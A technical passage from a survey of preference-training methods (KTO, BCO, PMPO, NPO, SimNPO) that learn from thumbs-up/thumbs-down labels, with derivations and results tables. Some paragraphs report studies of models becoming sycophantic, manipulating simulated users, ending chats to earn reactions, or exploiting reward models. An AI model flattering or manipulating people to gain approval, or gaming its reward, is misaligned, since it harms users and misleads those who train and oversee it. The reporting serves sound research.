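The more interesting test used HelpSteer2, where annotators rated each reply's helpfulness on a five-point scale. Only the top score counted as a thumbs-up, which made 38.65% of 14,442 outputs good. DPO trained on the same replies, arranged as 7,221 pairs. BCO beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat it only on the two smaller ones. Both good/bad marks and pairs lose some of the information in the ratings. Jung and colleagues had dropped ties, so no pair contained two top-rated replies, and in about 1,640 pairs (23%) neither reply earned a thumbs-up. In those pairs,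 DPO still favours the better reply, whereas BCO trains against both.

They also trained two instruction-tuned models on HelpSteer2. The MT-Bench column shows a judge's score out of 10, and the other two columns show win rates in percent.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.28 | 20.90 | 26.86 |
| with DPO | 8.17 | 25.99 | 29.50 |
| with KTO | 8.24 | 23.42 | 27.81 |
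| with BCO | 8.32 | 28.61 | 31.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.43 | 31.43 | 47.73 |
| with DPO | 8.40 | 30.95 | 47.82 |
| with KTO | 8.30 | 28.25 | 47.76 |
| with BCO | 8.59 | 30.54 | 50.60 |

The confidence intervals on Arena-Hard are about two points either side, so BCO's lead over DPO there is at most weak evidence that BCO is better. On AlpacaEval, IPO did better than BCO with both models.

The settings disadvantaged KTO. All methods shared a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ or lower, at most a tenth of what KTO's designers recommend for models of this size, and a low rate would by itself keep KTO close to the reference model. Jung and colleagues also report setting $\lambda_U$ to 1.58 on HelpSteer2. Bad outputs were already the majority, so this would give them about two and a half times the total weight of the good ones, whereas the recommendation is to give the good ones at least as much weight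 as the bad. $\lambda_U$ may be a misprint for $\lambda_D$. If it isn't, the comparison is weak evidence of how well KTO can perform.

### Learning from how users reply

None of these labels came from people using a product, and Jung and colleagues say their main limitation is the lack of a benchmark with real thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Users who never click still reply, and a reply such as "no, the other one" gives much the same information as a thumbs-down.

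In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) trained a model on such replies in a live game. A person sees ten abstract shapes and describes three to five of them, and the model must select exactly those. After each round of about 330 games, a copy of the untuned model, IDEFICS2-8B, labelled each move as good or bad based on the person's next message. A second version of this labeller could also answer "neutral". The paper compared rejection fine-tuning on the good moves with two methods that also use the bad ones, KTO and REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm.

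Their version of REINFORCE gave a good move a reward of 1 and a bad move a reward of −0.1. It also multiplied the penalty for a bad move by the move's current probability divided by its probability when the model made it, so the penalty shrinks as the move becomes rare. Only KTO needed a frozen reference model. The table gives the percentage of games won after training, which started at 31.4% for every method.

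| Method | Labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good moves only | good/bad | 55.1 | 66.9 | 78.7 |
| Good moves only | with neutral | 55.8 | 67.8 | 74.0 |
| REINFORCE | good/bad | 50.0 | 64.4 | 70.7 |
| REINFORCE | with neutral | 56.8 | 62.4 | 70.3 |
| KTO | good/bad | 45.1 | 52.0 | 46.9 |
| KTO | with neutral | 50.0 | 61.7 | 66.1 |

The best version reached 81.9% after three more rounds. Chen and colleagues then redeployed the original model, which won 33.0%, so the improvement did not come simply from players learning to work around the model's weaknesses.

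Penalising bad moves made the results worse in this case. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a penalty does not specify which of the many other moves the model should make instead. They add that penalties push the model towards a uniform distribution, but the squeezing effect makes the distribution less uniform.

Label quality probably matters at least as much. The labels for good moves were right more than 90% of the time, if a neutral reaction counts as approval. But roughly 15% of all good/bad labels were satisfactory moves marked as bad, often because the person had shown approval only by going on to the next shape. Bad labels outnumbered good ones by two or three to one, so about a fifth of the moves labelled bad were mislabelled. Adding a neutral label removes many of these moves from the bad examples, and KTO gained 19 points from it by round 3. Rejection fine-tuning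 never trains on moves labelled bad, so the same mistakes only leave it with less training data.

KTO also ran into problems in the repeated rounds. Each KTO run continued from the previous round's model, while the other methods started afresh, and in the second round the version with good/bad labels began to produce nonsensical commands. Changing the weights and blocking invalid commands removed the nonsense but did not restore the win rate. Chen and colleagues think more tuning might help. With one training run per method and about 330 games per cell, gaps of three or four points could be chance, but the gap between 78.7% and 46.9% is too large to be.

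### Noise in ordinary conversations

Praise is a less reliable sign of a good output in open conversation than in a game, where there is a right answer and a player has little reason to praise a wrong move. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two public collections of conversations, LMSYS, where people mostly test models, and WildChat, where they mostly use them. Complaints were common in later turns and praise was rare. In both collections, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, because people tend to thank a model for going along with a request it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these prompts were attempts to get around the model's safety training. A method that raises the probability of praised outputs would train the model to comply with such requests.

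Finding the feedback automatically adds more errors. On fully annotated conversations, GPT-4o-mini with the better of two prompts detected 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

Liu and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter models with KTO on feedback that GPT-4o-mini had labelled. For comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini write new answers and ran SFT on those. The table shows the results for WildChat. Higher scores are better on both benchmarks.

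| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on users' feedback | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| SFT, new answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| SFT, new answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| SFT, new answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

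KTO improved Mistral a lot and Vicuna hardly at all, and it scored lower than SFT on random prompts in every column. With the LMSYS data, it left Vicuna's MT-Bench score unchanged and lowered its WildBench score to 21.3. SFT had the advantage of training on a stronger model's answers, while KTO could only adjust the probabilities of outputs from older and often weaker models. The comparison shows that a good teacher model's answers are more useful than noisy labels on old outputs, but it doesn't isolate the value of the labels.

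Comparing the SFT rows with one another avoids that problem. Choosing prompts that had drawn complaints gave no consistent benefit over random prompts. Showing the complaint to the model that wrote the answers helped on MT-Bench's short questions but hurt on WildBench's longer ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute this kind of mixed result to the judges. They asked models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. On real conversations, the complaint raised the share of problems that Qwen3-8B fixed from 26% to 53%, and Gemini 3 Flash's share from 70% to 89%. In cases where only the revision with the complaint fixed the problem, a stronger Gemini model acting as judge preferred that revision 54% of the time for Qwen and 34% for Gemini 3 Flash, so an evaluation like that would hide a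 real benefit from feedback.

Their evidence is stronger for artificial errors than for real ones. The automatic check for whether a problem was fixed agreed closely with human annotators on errors the researchers had planted (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but only weakly on real conversations (0.24). They also trained no models, so they can't show that KTO would have done better under a fairer judge.

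The same study gives a rough idea of how much a bare thumbs-down leaves out. On planted errors, Qwen3-8B fixed 49.2% with no feedback, 59.5% when told only that something was wrong, 65.9% when told what was wrong, and 80.8% when told how to fix it. The bare label provided about a third of the benefit of a full correction. A complaint also doesn't always mean the answer was bad. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real complaints, it classified only 47.9% as ones that should apply to everyone asking the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan has changed the request, and training against the first recipe would teach the model to avoid an answer that fit the original request.

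### What a thumbs-up can reward

Users may also approve of things that are bad for them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's main models at the time, that made it markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

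The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which OpenAI used in reinforcement learning as one of several signals for scoring the model's new responses. OpenAI did not use KTO, which would have trained the model on the outputs that users had rated. Scoring new responses requires a predictor of what users would like, and the model can learn to produce replies that the predictor scores higher than anything in the original data.

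OpenAI blamed user feedback only in part. Its early assessment was that several changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", so it probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's account doesn't include an experiment that removes only the new reward, so the size of the reward's contribution is unknown.

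The tests before release had the same weakness as the training signal, because a model that has learned to seek approval will pass a test that measures approval. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. The offline evaluations also looked good, but none of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway.

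*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a controlled live test of three versions of a model, trained with no weight, moderate weight or heavy weight on a reward model that predicted users' "Love" reactions. Each version answered at least a million prompts. More weight brought more "Love" reactions, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The heavily weighted version also began ending conversations unnecessarily, presumably because farewells attract such reactions.

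KTO does not protect against bad feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes running KTO in a loop on simulated users. In each round, the latest model talked to the users, and KTO then trained it on the conversations with especially positive or negative ratings. Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned to manipulate the users. The paper attributes this to the imperfect feedback and predicts that other training methods would produce it too. KTO can ignore a label that the rest of the data contradicts, but this does not help when thousands of users all reward flattery.

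## PMPO: why bad examples need a reference term and good ones do not

KTO and BCO scale the push on each output by a function of its implied reward. *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the plain losses $L^{+}$ and $L^{-}$ and derives the KL term a developer must add to make $L^{-}$ safe. This term ties the policy to the reference model and appears only when the labels are bad. The method is called PMPO, for preference-based MPO. MPO, or maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, is an earlier reinforcement learning algorithm by some of the same researchers.

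### The target with good labels

The aim is to maximise the chance that the policy's output is good. Let $p(\text{good} \mid y)$ be the probability that output $y$ is good, which is 1 or 0 if the labels are clear-cut. The derivation leaves out the prompt to keep the formulas short. For any distribution $q$ over outputs,

$$\log \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, p(\text{good} \mid y) \;\geq\; \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)\, p(\text{good} \mid y)}{q(y)}$$

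Expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method, uses such a bound in two steps. It chooses the $q$ that makes the bound exact for the current policy, then holds $q$ fixed and changes the policy to raise the bound. Here the current policy is the reference model, and the bound is exact when

$$q(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p(\text{good} \mid y)}{P_{\text{good}}}$$

where $P_{\text{good}}$ is the reference model's chance of producing a good output. This $q$ is the reference distribution restricted to good outputs and rescaled. For the prompt with four possible answers, $P_{\text{good}}$ is 0.60 and $q$ gives A and B 0.50 each.

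In the second step, only $\log \pi_\theta$ depends on the parameters, so this step maximises $\sum_y q(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)$. With good labels, this is rejection fine-tuning, which Qin and Springenberg derived from a different bound. The samples come from the reference model, but its probabilities do not appear in the loss.

### The same target with bad labels

Now suppose the developer has only bad labels. Since $p(\text{good} \mid y) = 1 - p(\text{bad} \mid y)$, the same objective becomes

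$$\sum_y q(y)\log \pi_\theta(y) = \frac{1}{P_{\text{good}}}\Big[\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \log \pi_\theta(y) \;-\; \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p(\text{bad} \mid y) \log \pi_\theta(y)\Big]$$

Apart from a constant, the first sum in the bracket is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. The second is the average log-likelihood of the bad outputs times $P_{\text{bad}}$, the reference model's chance of producing one. Rescaling and changing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

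$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^{-}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \frac{1}{P_{\text{bad}}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The first term is $L^{-}$, averaged over the bad outputs. The second is equivalent to an SFT loss that uses all of the reference model's outputs, good and bad, as demonstrations.

In 100 samples from the reference model, about 30 are A, 30 are B, 35 are C and 5 are D. The KL term trains the policy to imitate all 100, and the bad-output term subtracts the imitation of the 40 bad ones, C and D. The two terms cancel on C and D, leaving the imitation of A and B. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) similarly interprets the extra term in AsymRE, a reinforcement learning method from Meta, as imitation of an older policy's responses.

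The KL term thus supplies the target that a bad label lacks. PMPO's full loss combines both kinds of label:

$$L_{\text{PMPO}} = -\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^{+}}\big[\log \pi_\theta\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^{-}}\big[\log \pi_\theta\big] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between good and bad labels. With good labels only, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta$ can be zero. With bad labels only, $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta$ replaces $1/P_{\text{bad}}$.

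### How large the KL weight must be

The paper has no worked example, so the following calculation applies the loss to the invented four-answer prompt. Only C and D carry bad labels. They make up 0.875 and 0.125 of the rejected samples, and $\alpha = 0$. Collecting the terms for each answer gives, up to a constant,

$$L = -\,0.30\beta\,(\log \pi_A + \log \pi_B) \;-\; (0.35\beta - 0.875)\log \pi_C \;-\; (0.05\beta - 0.125)\log \pi_D$$

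If the coefficient of $\log \pi_C$ is negative, the loss falls without bound as C's probability goes to zero. The coefficient is negative for any $\beta$ below 0.875/0.35 = 2.5, and D gives the same threshold. The loss is therefore bounded below only if $\beta$ is at least 2.5, which is $1/P_{\text{bad}}$. At exactly 2.5, the terms for C and D vanish and the loss is ordinary SFT on A and B. Above 2.5, the loss also trains the model to imitate C and D to some extent.

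| KL weight β | A and B, each | C | D | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 2.5 | no minimum | – | – | – |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.67 |

The KL term also changes where the probability taken from bad outputs goes. If only C has a bad label, the exact weight is 1/0.35, or 2.86, and the optimum is 0.46 each for A and B and 0.08 for D. Removing C and rescaling the rest gives the same result. Plain steps against C do not, because they squeeze D.

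The exact weight is 1.1 for a prompt where the reference model is wrong 90% of the time and 10 for a prompt where it is wrong 10% of the time. Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace it with one $\beta$ for all prompts. With $\beta = 2.5$, the loss has no minimum on a prompt where the reference model is wrong 10% of the time. On a prompt where the reference model is wrong 80% of the time, the model that minimizes the loss is still wrong 67% of the time. Dividing the sum over bad outputs by the total number of samples instead of the number of bad ones would make the exact weight 1 for every prompt.

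At the exact weight, bad labels lead to the same optimum as good labels would. Le Roux and colleagues describe the same cancellation as a drawback. They show that the loss of plain REINFORCE on stored samples consists of a pull towards the good outputs, a push away from the bad ones and a third term controlled by the baseline, a number subtracted from every reward. A negative baseline pulls the policy towards the model that produced the samples. With rewards of +1 and −1, a baseline of −1 guarantees stability, but it turns the rewards into 2 and 0, so the bad examples drop out. This is a drawback for a developer who has both kinds of label, but the cancellation helps one who has only bad labels because it recovers the good outputs that nobody marked.

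### The direction of the KL divergence

PMPO uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which reverses the order of the two models in the usual penalty. This KL becomes infinite when the policy gives zero probability to an output that the reference model can produce, so it can offset the unbounded fall of $L^{-}$.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used PMPO with the KL term reversed. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned to play Minecraft by practising inside a learned simulation of the game. They set $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.3$ and chose $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ to keep the policy closer to reasonable behaviour. This direction heavily penalises actions the reference policy would almost never take, but the penalty for ruling out an action entirely is finite. In the four-answer example, the KL is only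 0.51 when the probabilities of C and D fall to zero, so no weight on it makes the loss bounded.

Dreamer 4 was nevertheless the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone. It probably avoided the problem because it trained on fresh actions from its current policy. As an action becomes rarer, it makes up less of the bad data, so training pushes its probability down less.

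Abdolmaleki and colleagues also compare PMPO with the paired method IPO. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the two losses have the same likelihood terms, up to a constant factor, but different penalties. On samples from the reference model, PMPO penalises the average of $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$, while IPO penalises its variance. Training that makes all the sampled outputs less likely by the same factor therefore raises PMPO's penalty but not IPO's.

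### Thresholds in actual training

Except where they varied it, Abdolmaleki and colleagues used a KL weight of 0 when training on good labels only, 0.5 on both kinds and 2.0 on bad labels only. They tested the weight most systematically on simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure run, stand or walk. In each state, the policy proposed four actions, and a learned value function ranked them to label the top two good and the bottom two bad.

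Learning from bad labels alone worked well only when the KL weight $\beta$ was above 1.0, and training without the KL term could quickly collapse. Learning from good labels alone worked at every value from 0 to 2.0. With both kinds of label, the agent could learn over a wider range of values but generally needed $\beta$ above 0.5 to perform best on all tasks. In the language-model experiment, learning from bad labels alone also required $\beta$ above 1.

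These thresholds are lower than the one that guarantees a bounded loss. Half the samples were bad by construction, so the exact weight for training on bad labels alone is 1/0.5 = 2, which is also the default. Abdolmaleki and colleagues write on their conference poster that the derivation suggests a weight of at least 1. A weight of 1 is the lowest value $1/P_{\text{bad}}$ can take, and it guarantees a bounded loss only if every output is bad.

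Two features of the experiments probably explain why lower weights were enough. An output's label depended on the other samples it was compared with, so many outputs were sometimes labeled good and sometimes bad. With half the labels bad, the net weight on an output is proportional to $\beta - 2p(\text{bad} \mid y)$. An output that always lands in the bottom half requires $\beta = 2$, but one that lands there half the time requires only $\beta = 1$. Abdolmaleki and colleagues also replaced the reference model with the current policy every few steps, which left less time for the unbounded loss to harm the policy.

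The four-answer example suggests another reason why $\beta = 1$ matters. If A is slightly ahead of B, steps against the bad answers widen its lead, through the rich-get-richer dynamic described earlier, while the KL term pulls A and B back towards equality. The net effect on the gap between their logits is proportional to $\beta - 1$, so the gap closes only if $\beta$ is above 1. When $\beta$ is between 1 and 2.5, the loss has no minimum, but the probabilities of A and B still approach 0.50 each while the logits of C and D keep falling. This is harmless with four free logits, but in a real network, continually pushing C and D down also changes other outputs.

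Training on good labels alone is insensitive to $\beta$ for the same algebraic reason. The KL term then makes the policy imitate the reference model as well as the good outputs. With $\beta = 2$, the optimum in the example has a 0.73 chance of a correct answer instead of 1. Each round makes less progress, but the loss stays bounded and the policy keeps improving over repeated rounds.

With both kinds of label, the default reference weight of $\beta = 0.5$ is too low to bound the loss. When half the samples are bad and $\alpha = 0.5$, boundedness requires $\beta = 1$ if some outputs are always bad. At $\beta = 0.5$, the loss pushes down the probability of any output that lands in the bottom half more than three quarters of the time, and does so without limit. This goes beyond the target in the derivation, because the policy is still trained against the worst outputs after their imitation has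 been cancelled.

### PMPO on a language model

For the language-model test, Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small pretrained model from Google, on 500,000 prompts from the LMSYS conversations. The model generated four replies to each prompt, and a reward model trained on human preferences ranked them. The top two again counted as good and the bottom two as bad. Training took about 4,000 steps of 128 prompts each.

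All three versions of PMPO raised the reward. The version trained on both kinds of label learned faster than the versions trained on only one, and it was competitive with DPO trained on the best and worst reply to each prompt. GPT-4 preferred the PMPO models' replies to the base model's on held-out prompts, but this is a weak test because the base model had not been trained as an assistant.

The version trained on both kinds of label was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model. Partway through training, it learned what the paper calls a pathological behaviour, and its win rate in GPT-4's comparisons dropped. Reward hacking is common when a policy trains against a learned reward, and a KL term limits it only if the term's weight is high enough. The low weight of 0.5 may have contributed, but the version trained on only good labels had no KL term at all and exploited the reward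 model more slowly, so faster optimisation is at least part of the explanation.

A reward model ranked all four replies to each prompt, so every bad reply came with good ones for the same prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't show that PMPO can learn from labels collected one at a time. The robot experiment comes closer to using unpaired data.

### Robot stacking with one label per state

In the robot experiment, a simulated arm had to stack coloured shapes using camera images. Abdolmaleki and colleagues started from 140,000 recorded episodes of a reinforcement learning run. They trained a value function on all the episodes and used it to label the actions in the first 40,000 as accepted or rejected, with one label per recorded state.

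The exact KL term could not be computed because the reference policy's logits were not available. Training the policy to imitate all 140,000 episodes replaced it, which is legitimate because the KL term also trains the policy to imitate the reference behaviour.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all episodes | 24 |
| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Accepted actions plus imitation | 26 |
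| Rejected actions plus imitation | 77 |
| Accepted and rejected actions plus imitation | 93 |

Imitating all the episodes does poorly because many of them are bad. The accepted actions are good but scarce, so adding them to the imitation data does not outweigh the bad episodes. Subtracting the rejected actions cancels much of the bad data, as in the derivation, and roughly triples the reward. This result shows that bad labels can help far more than good ones when unlabelled data are plentiful.

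Abdolmaleki and colleagues say that they built the dataset to make the effect strong, and that the effect may be weaker in more natural settings. If the episodes are in chronological order, the 100,000 unlabelled ones come from later in the run, when the robot was better at the task, so removing the early failures would leave mostly skilled behaviour to imitate. A comparison with imitation of the later episodes alone would be informative, but the paper does not report one.

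### Estimating the KL term

The cancellation works only if the KL term is accurate, and Abdolmaleki and colleagues give this as the method's main limitation. If the term is estimated from a few samples that don't include an output labeled bad, nothing opposes the push to lower that output's probability. In the four-answer example, four samples from the reference model miss D 81% of the time.

Computing the exact KL divergence between two language models would require a sum over every possible text. PMPO instead samples an output from the reference model. At each position in that output, it computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary, then adds up the results. Only the text before each position is sampled, so the sum also covers tokens that the sample does not contain.

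Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, prove that the exact per-token estimate is correct on average and never noisier than the usual one, which compares only the probabilities of the sampled tokens. They measured the divergence between a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews and its reference model. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.11 for the exact estimate and 0.16 for the usual one, around a mean of 6.76. Using the exact estimate in reinforcement learning also made results more consistent across runs. They studied the divergence with the policy first, but the same argument applies to PMPO's divergence, which puts the reference model first and uses samples from it.

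A better estimate doesn't help if the bad outputs come from a source other than the reference model. The derivation assumes that they are samples from that model, so that the KL term contains the same outputs in the same proportions. Suppose another model supplied the bad examples for the four-answer prompt, half of them C and half D. The reference model gives D a probability of only 0.05, so the loss is bounded only if $\beta$ is at least $0.5/0.05 = 10$. At that weight, the optimum gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, and the chance of a correct answer rises only from 0.60 to 0.67. A developer with stored failures from other models must choose between an unbounded loss and a KL term so strong that the policy hardly improves.

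## NPO and SimNPO: training on bad examples alone, with and without a reference model

Training on bad examples alone is mainly used in practice for machine unlearning, in which a developer fine-tunes a model to forget something it should not reproduce, such as a person's private details, a copyrighted book or knowledge useful for making biological weapons. Developers do this because retraining the model without the text containing it would cost too much. The text to be forgotten is called the forget set, and every output in it is undesirable. These outputs come from documents rather than the model's own samples, so PMPO's cancellation does not apply to them.

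Unlearning has a clear standard of success, which is a model trained on everything except the forget set. If asked about a person it has never read about, this retrained model would probably make a fluent wrong guess, and it would give the true answer a low but nonzero probability. The losses in this section can't use the retrained model, because unlearning is meant to avoid that training. Researchers train one only to score their methods.

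The simplest method, gradient ascent, minimises the unbounded loss $L^{-}$ on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent soon reduced the model's usefulness to zero, which they call catastrophic collapse. Many developers add a retain term, an SFT loss on other data that the model should not forget, which means the model also learns from good examples.

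### DPO without the preferred output

Zhang and colleagues start from DPO's loss and delete the preferred output's implied reward. The result is negative preference optimization, or NPO:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta\, r_\theta(x,y))\big] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

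Apart from the factor $2/\beta$, this is BCO's loss on bad outputs with the threshold at zero. It cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of $L^{-}$ multiplied by a weight, where $p$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the output's probabilities under the policy and the reference model:

$$W = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

The weight is 1 at the start, when the two models are identical, and shrinks as the output becomes less likely. Suppose training has made an output 100 times less likely than under the reference model. With $\beta = 1$, the weight is 2 × 0.01/1.01, or about 0.02, so training on that output has almost stopped. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio of 0.01 becomes $0.01^{0.1} = 0.63$, and the weight is still 0.77. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

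### Why NPO collapses more slowly

Suppose a step at full weight lowers an output's log-likelihood by one nat. Gradient ascent keeps lowering it at that rate indefinitely. Under NPO, the step shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{\beta r}$ once the implied reward $r$ is well below zero, so $r$ falls logarithmically with the number of steps. The table gives the implied reward in this idealised case.

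| Steps | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | −7.9 | −2.9 |
| 100 | −100 | −29 | −5.3 |
| 1,000 | −1,000 | −53 | −7.6 |

NPO never stops lowering a bad output's probability, since its loss reaches zero only when that probability does. But it slows down enough that developers have a long period when they can end training.

Zhang and colleagues prove the same contrast between linear and logarithmic movement for logistic regression. Their theorem assumes no more forget examples than parameters, inputs of bounded size, and inputs that are almost perpendicular, so that unlearning one barely affects the rest. It measures movement only by how much the predictions on the forget examples change. The theorem does not cover collapse, in which changes to shared parameters damage the model's responses to other prompts, so the case for NPO in language models depends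 on experiments.

### Results on invented authors

Their main experiment used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. The authors do not exist, so the model cannot have learned about them elsewhere, and retraining without them takes little compute.

TOFU scores forgetting by comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one. For each forgotten question, it divides the average probability of five wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased correct answer, after adjusting for length. Forget quality is the p-value from a statistical test of whether the two models' ratios have different distributions, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A model that gives the correct answer too low a probability also fails,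 because its ratios differ from the retrained model's. A second score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine measures on questions about the remaining authors, real authors and facts about the world.

When Llama-2-7B-chat had to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO achieved a forget quality above 0.05. The methods that failed included gradient ascent with a retain term, a modified KTO, and DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer. At 10%, only NPO with a retain term combined meaningful forgetting with good utility. Zhang and colleagues report each method at the epoch with its best forget quality, which a developer could not identify without a retrained model. This choice favours unstable methods, but gradient ascent still failed.

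The retain term also improved forgetting. When forgetting 10% of the authors, raising its weight from 0 to 2 increased both forget quality and utility, although a weight of 5 lowered forget quality again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, which leaves a well-formed wrong answer like the retrained model's. Larger forget sets needed a higher retain weight. When forgetting half the authors, forget quality was only about 0.001 with equal weights, but a retain weight of 5 raised it above 0.05, with utility above 0.55. A weight of 12 passed the same thresholds when forgetting 90%.

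NPO still doesn't specify which answers should replace the forgotten ones. The replacements come from what the model already knows and from the retain data, although Wang and colleagues found that NPO's updates on TOFU pointed towards the model's eventual answers throughout training.

### SimNPO and the case against the reference model

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, argue that NPO measures progress from the wrong starting point. Its weight depends on how far an output has fallen from its probability under the reference model, and the reference model is the one that memorised the forget set. An output that was unlikely from the beginning has to fall as far as a memorised one before NPO eases off. They call this reference model bias. Their alternative, SimNPO, replaces the implied reward with the output's average log-likelihood per token:

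$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right], \qquad W' = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}$$

Here $|y|$ is the output's length in tokens, $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and $W'$ is the gradient weight when the margin $\gamma$ is 0. Fan and colleagues found that a margin of 0 gave the best balance between forgetting and utility. *CALIBURN* (2026) points out that the 1 in the denominator replaces the reference model's probability. Training no longer requires a frozen model, which makes SimNPO computationally lighter than NPO, as *Cascade* (2026) notes.

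Two invented 20-token answers show the difference in weighting. The model has memorised the first, which starts at a log-likelihood of −2, and has never seen the second, which starts at −30. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$ for NPO and 2.5 for SimNPO, both within the ranges that Fan and colleagues searched. It omits SimNPO's division by length, which is the same for both answers.

| Answer | Log-likelihood now | NPO weight | SimNPO weight |
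|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | −2 (start) | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Unseen | −30 (start) | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Memorised | −40 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Unseen | −40 | 0.54 | 0.01 |

NPO at first pushes equally hard on the memorised answer and the one the model never learned. By the time both have reached −40, it barely pushes on the memorised answer but still pushes at more than half strength on the other. SimNPO pushes mainly on the memorised answer from the start, then equally on both once they are equally unlikely.

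Fan and colleagues created this situation on TOFU by splitting the 5% forget set in half and training the original model on only one half. They then applied unlearning to both halves.

| Measure | Before unlearning | After NPO | After SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality, memorised half | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Forget quality, unseen half | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Utility | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

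NPO failed completely on the half of the forget set that came from the training data. The test is extreme, since a real forget set normally contains only training data, but models do memorise some training text better than other text.

Their other example concerns length. On the ordinary 5% task, NPO's forget quality was 0.58 for the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 for the longer half. Fan and colleagues consider long answers easier to unlearn, because each step lowers the probability of more tokens and the average log-likelihood falls faster. NPO therefore puts too much of the training into long answers and too little into short ones. Both halves passed the 0.05 threshold, so this is much weaker evidence than the memorisation test.

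A developer could also address the length problem while keeping the reference model, by dividing NPO's log-ratio by length. Fan and colleagues found that dividing by length improved forgetting a lot even for gradient ascent with a retain term, which has no reference model with or without the division. SimNPO both divides by length and drops the reference model, so its advantage over NPO doesn't show how much dropping it contributes.

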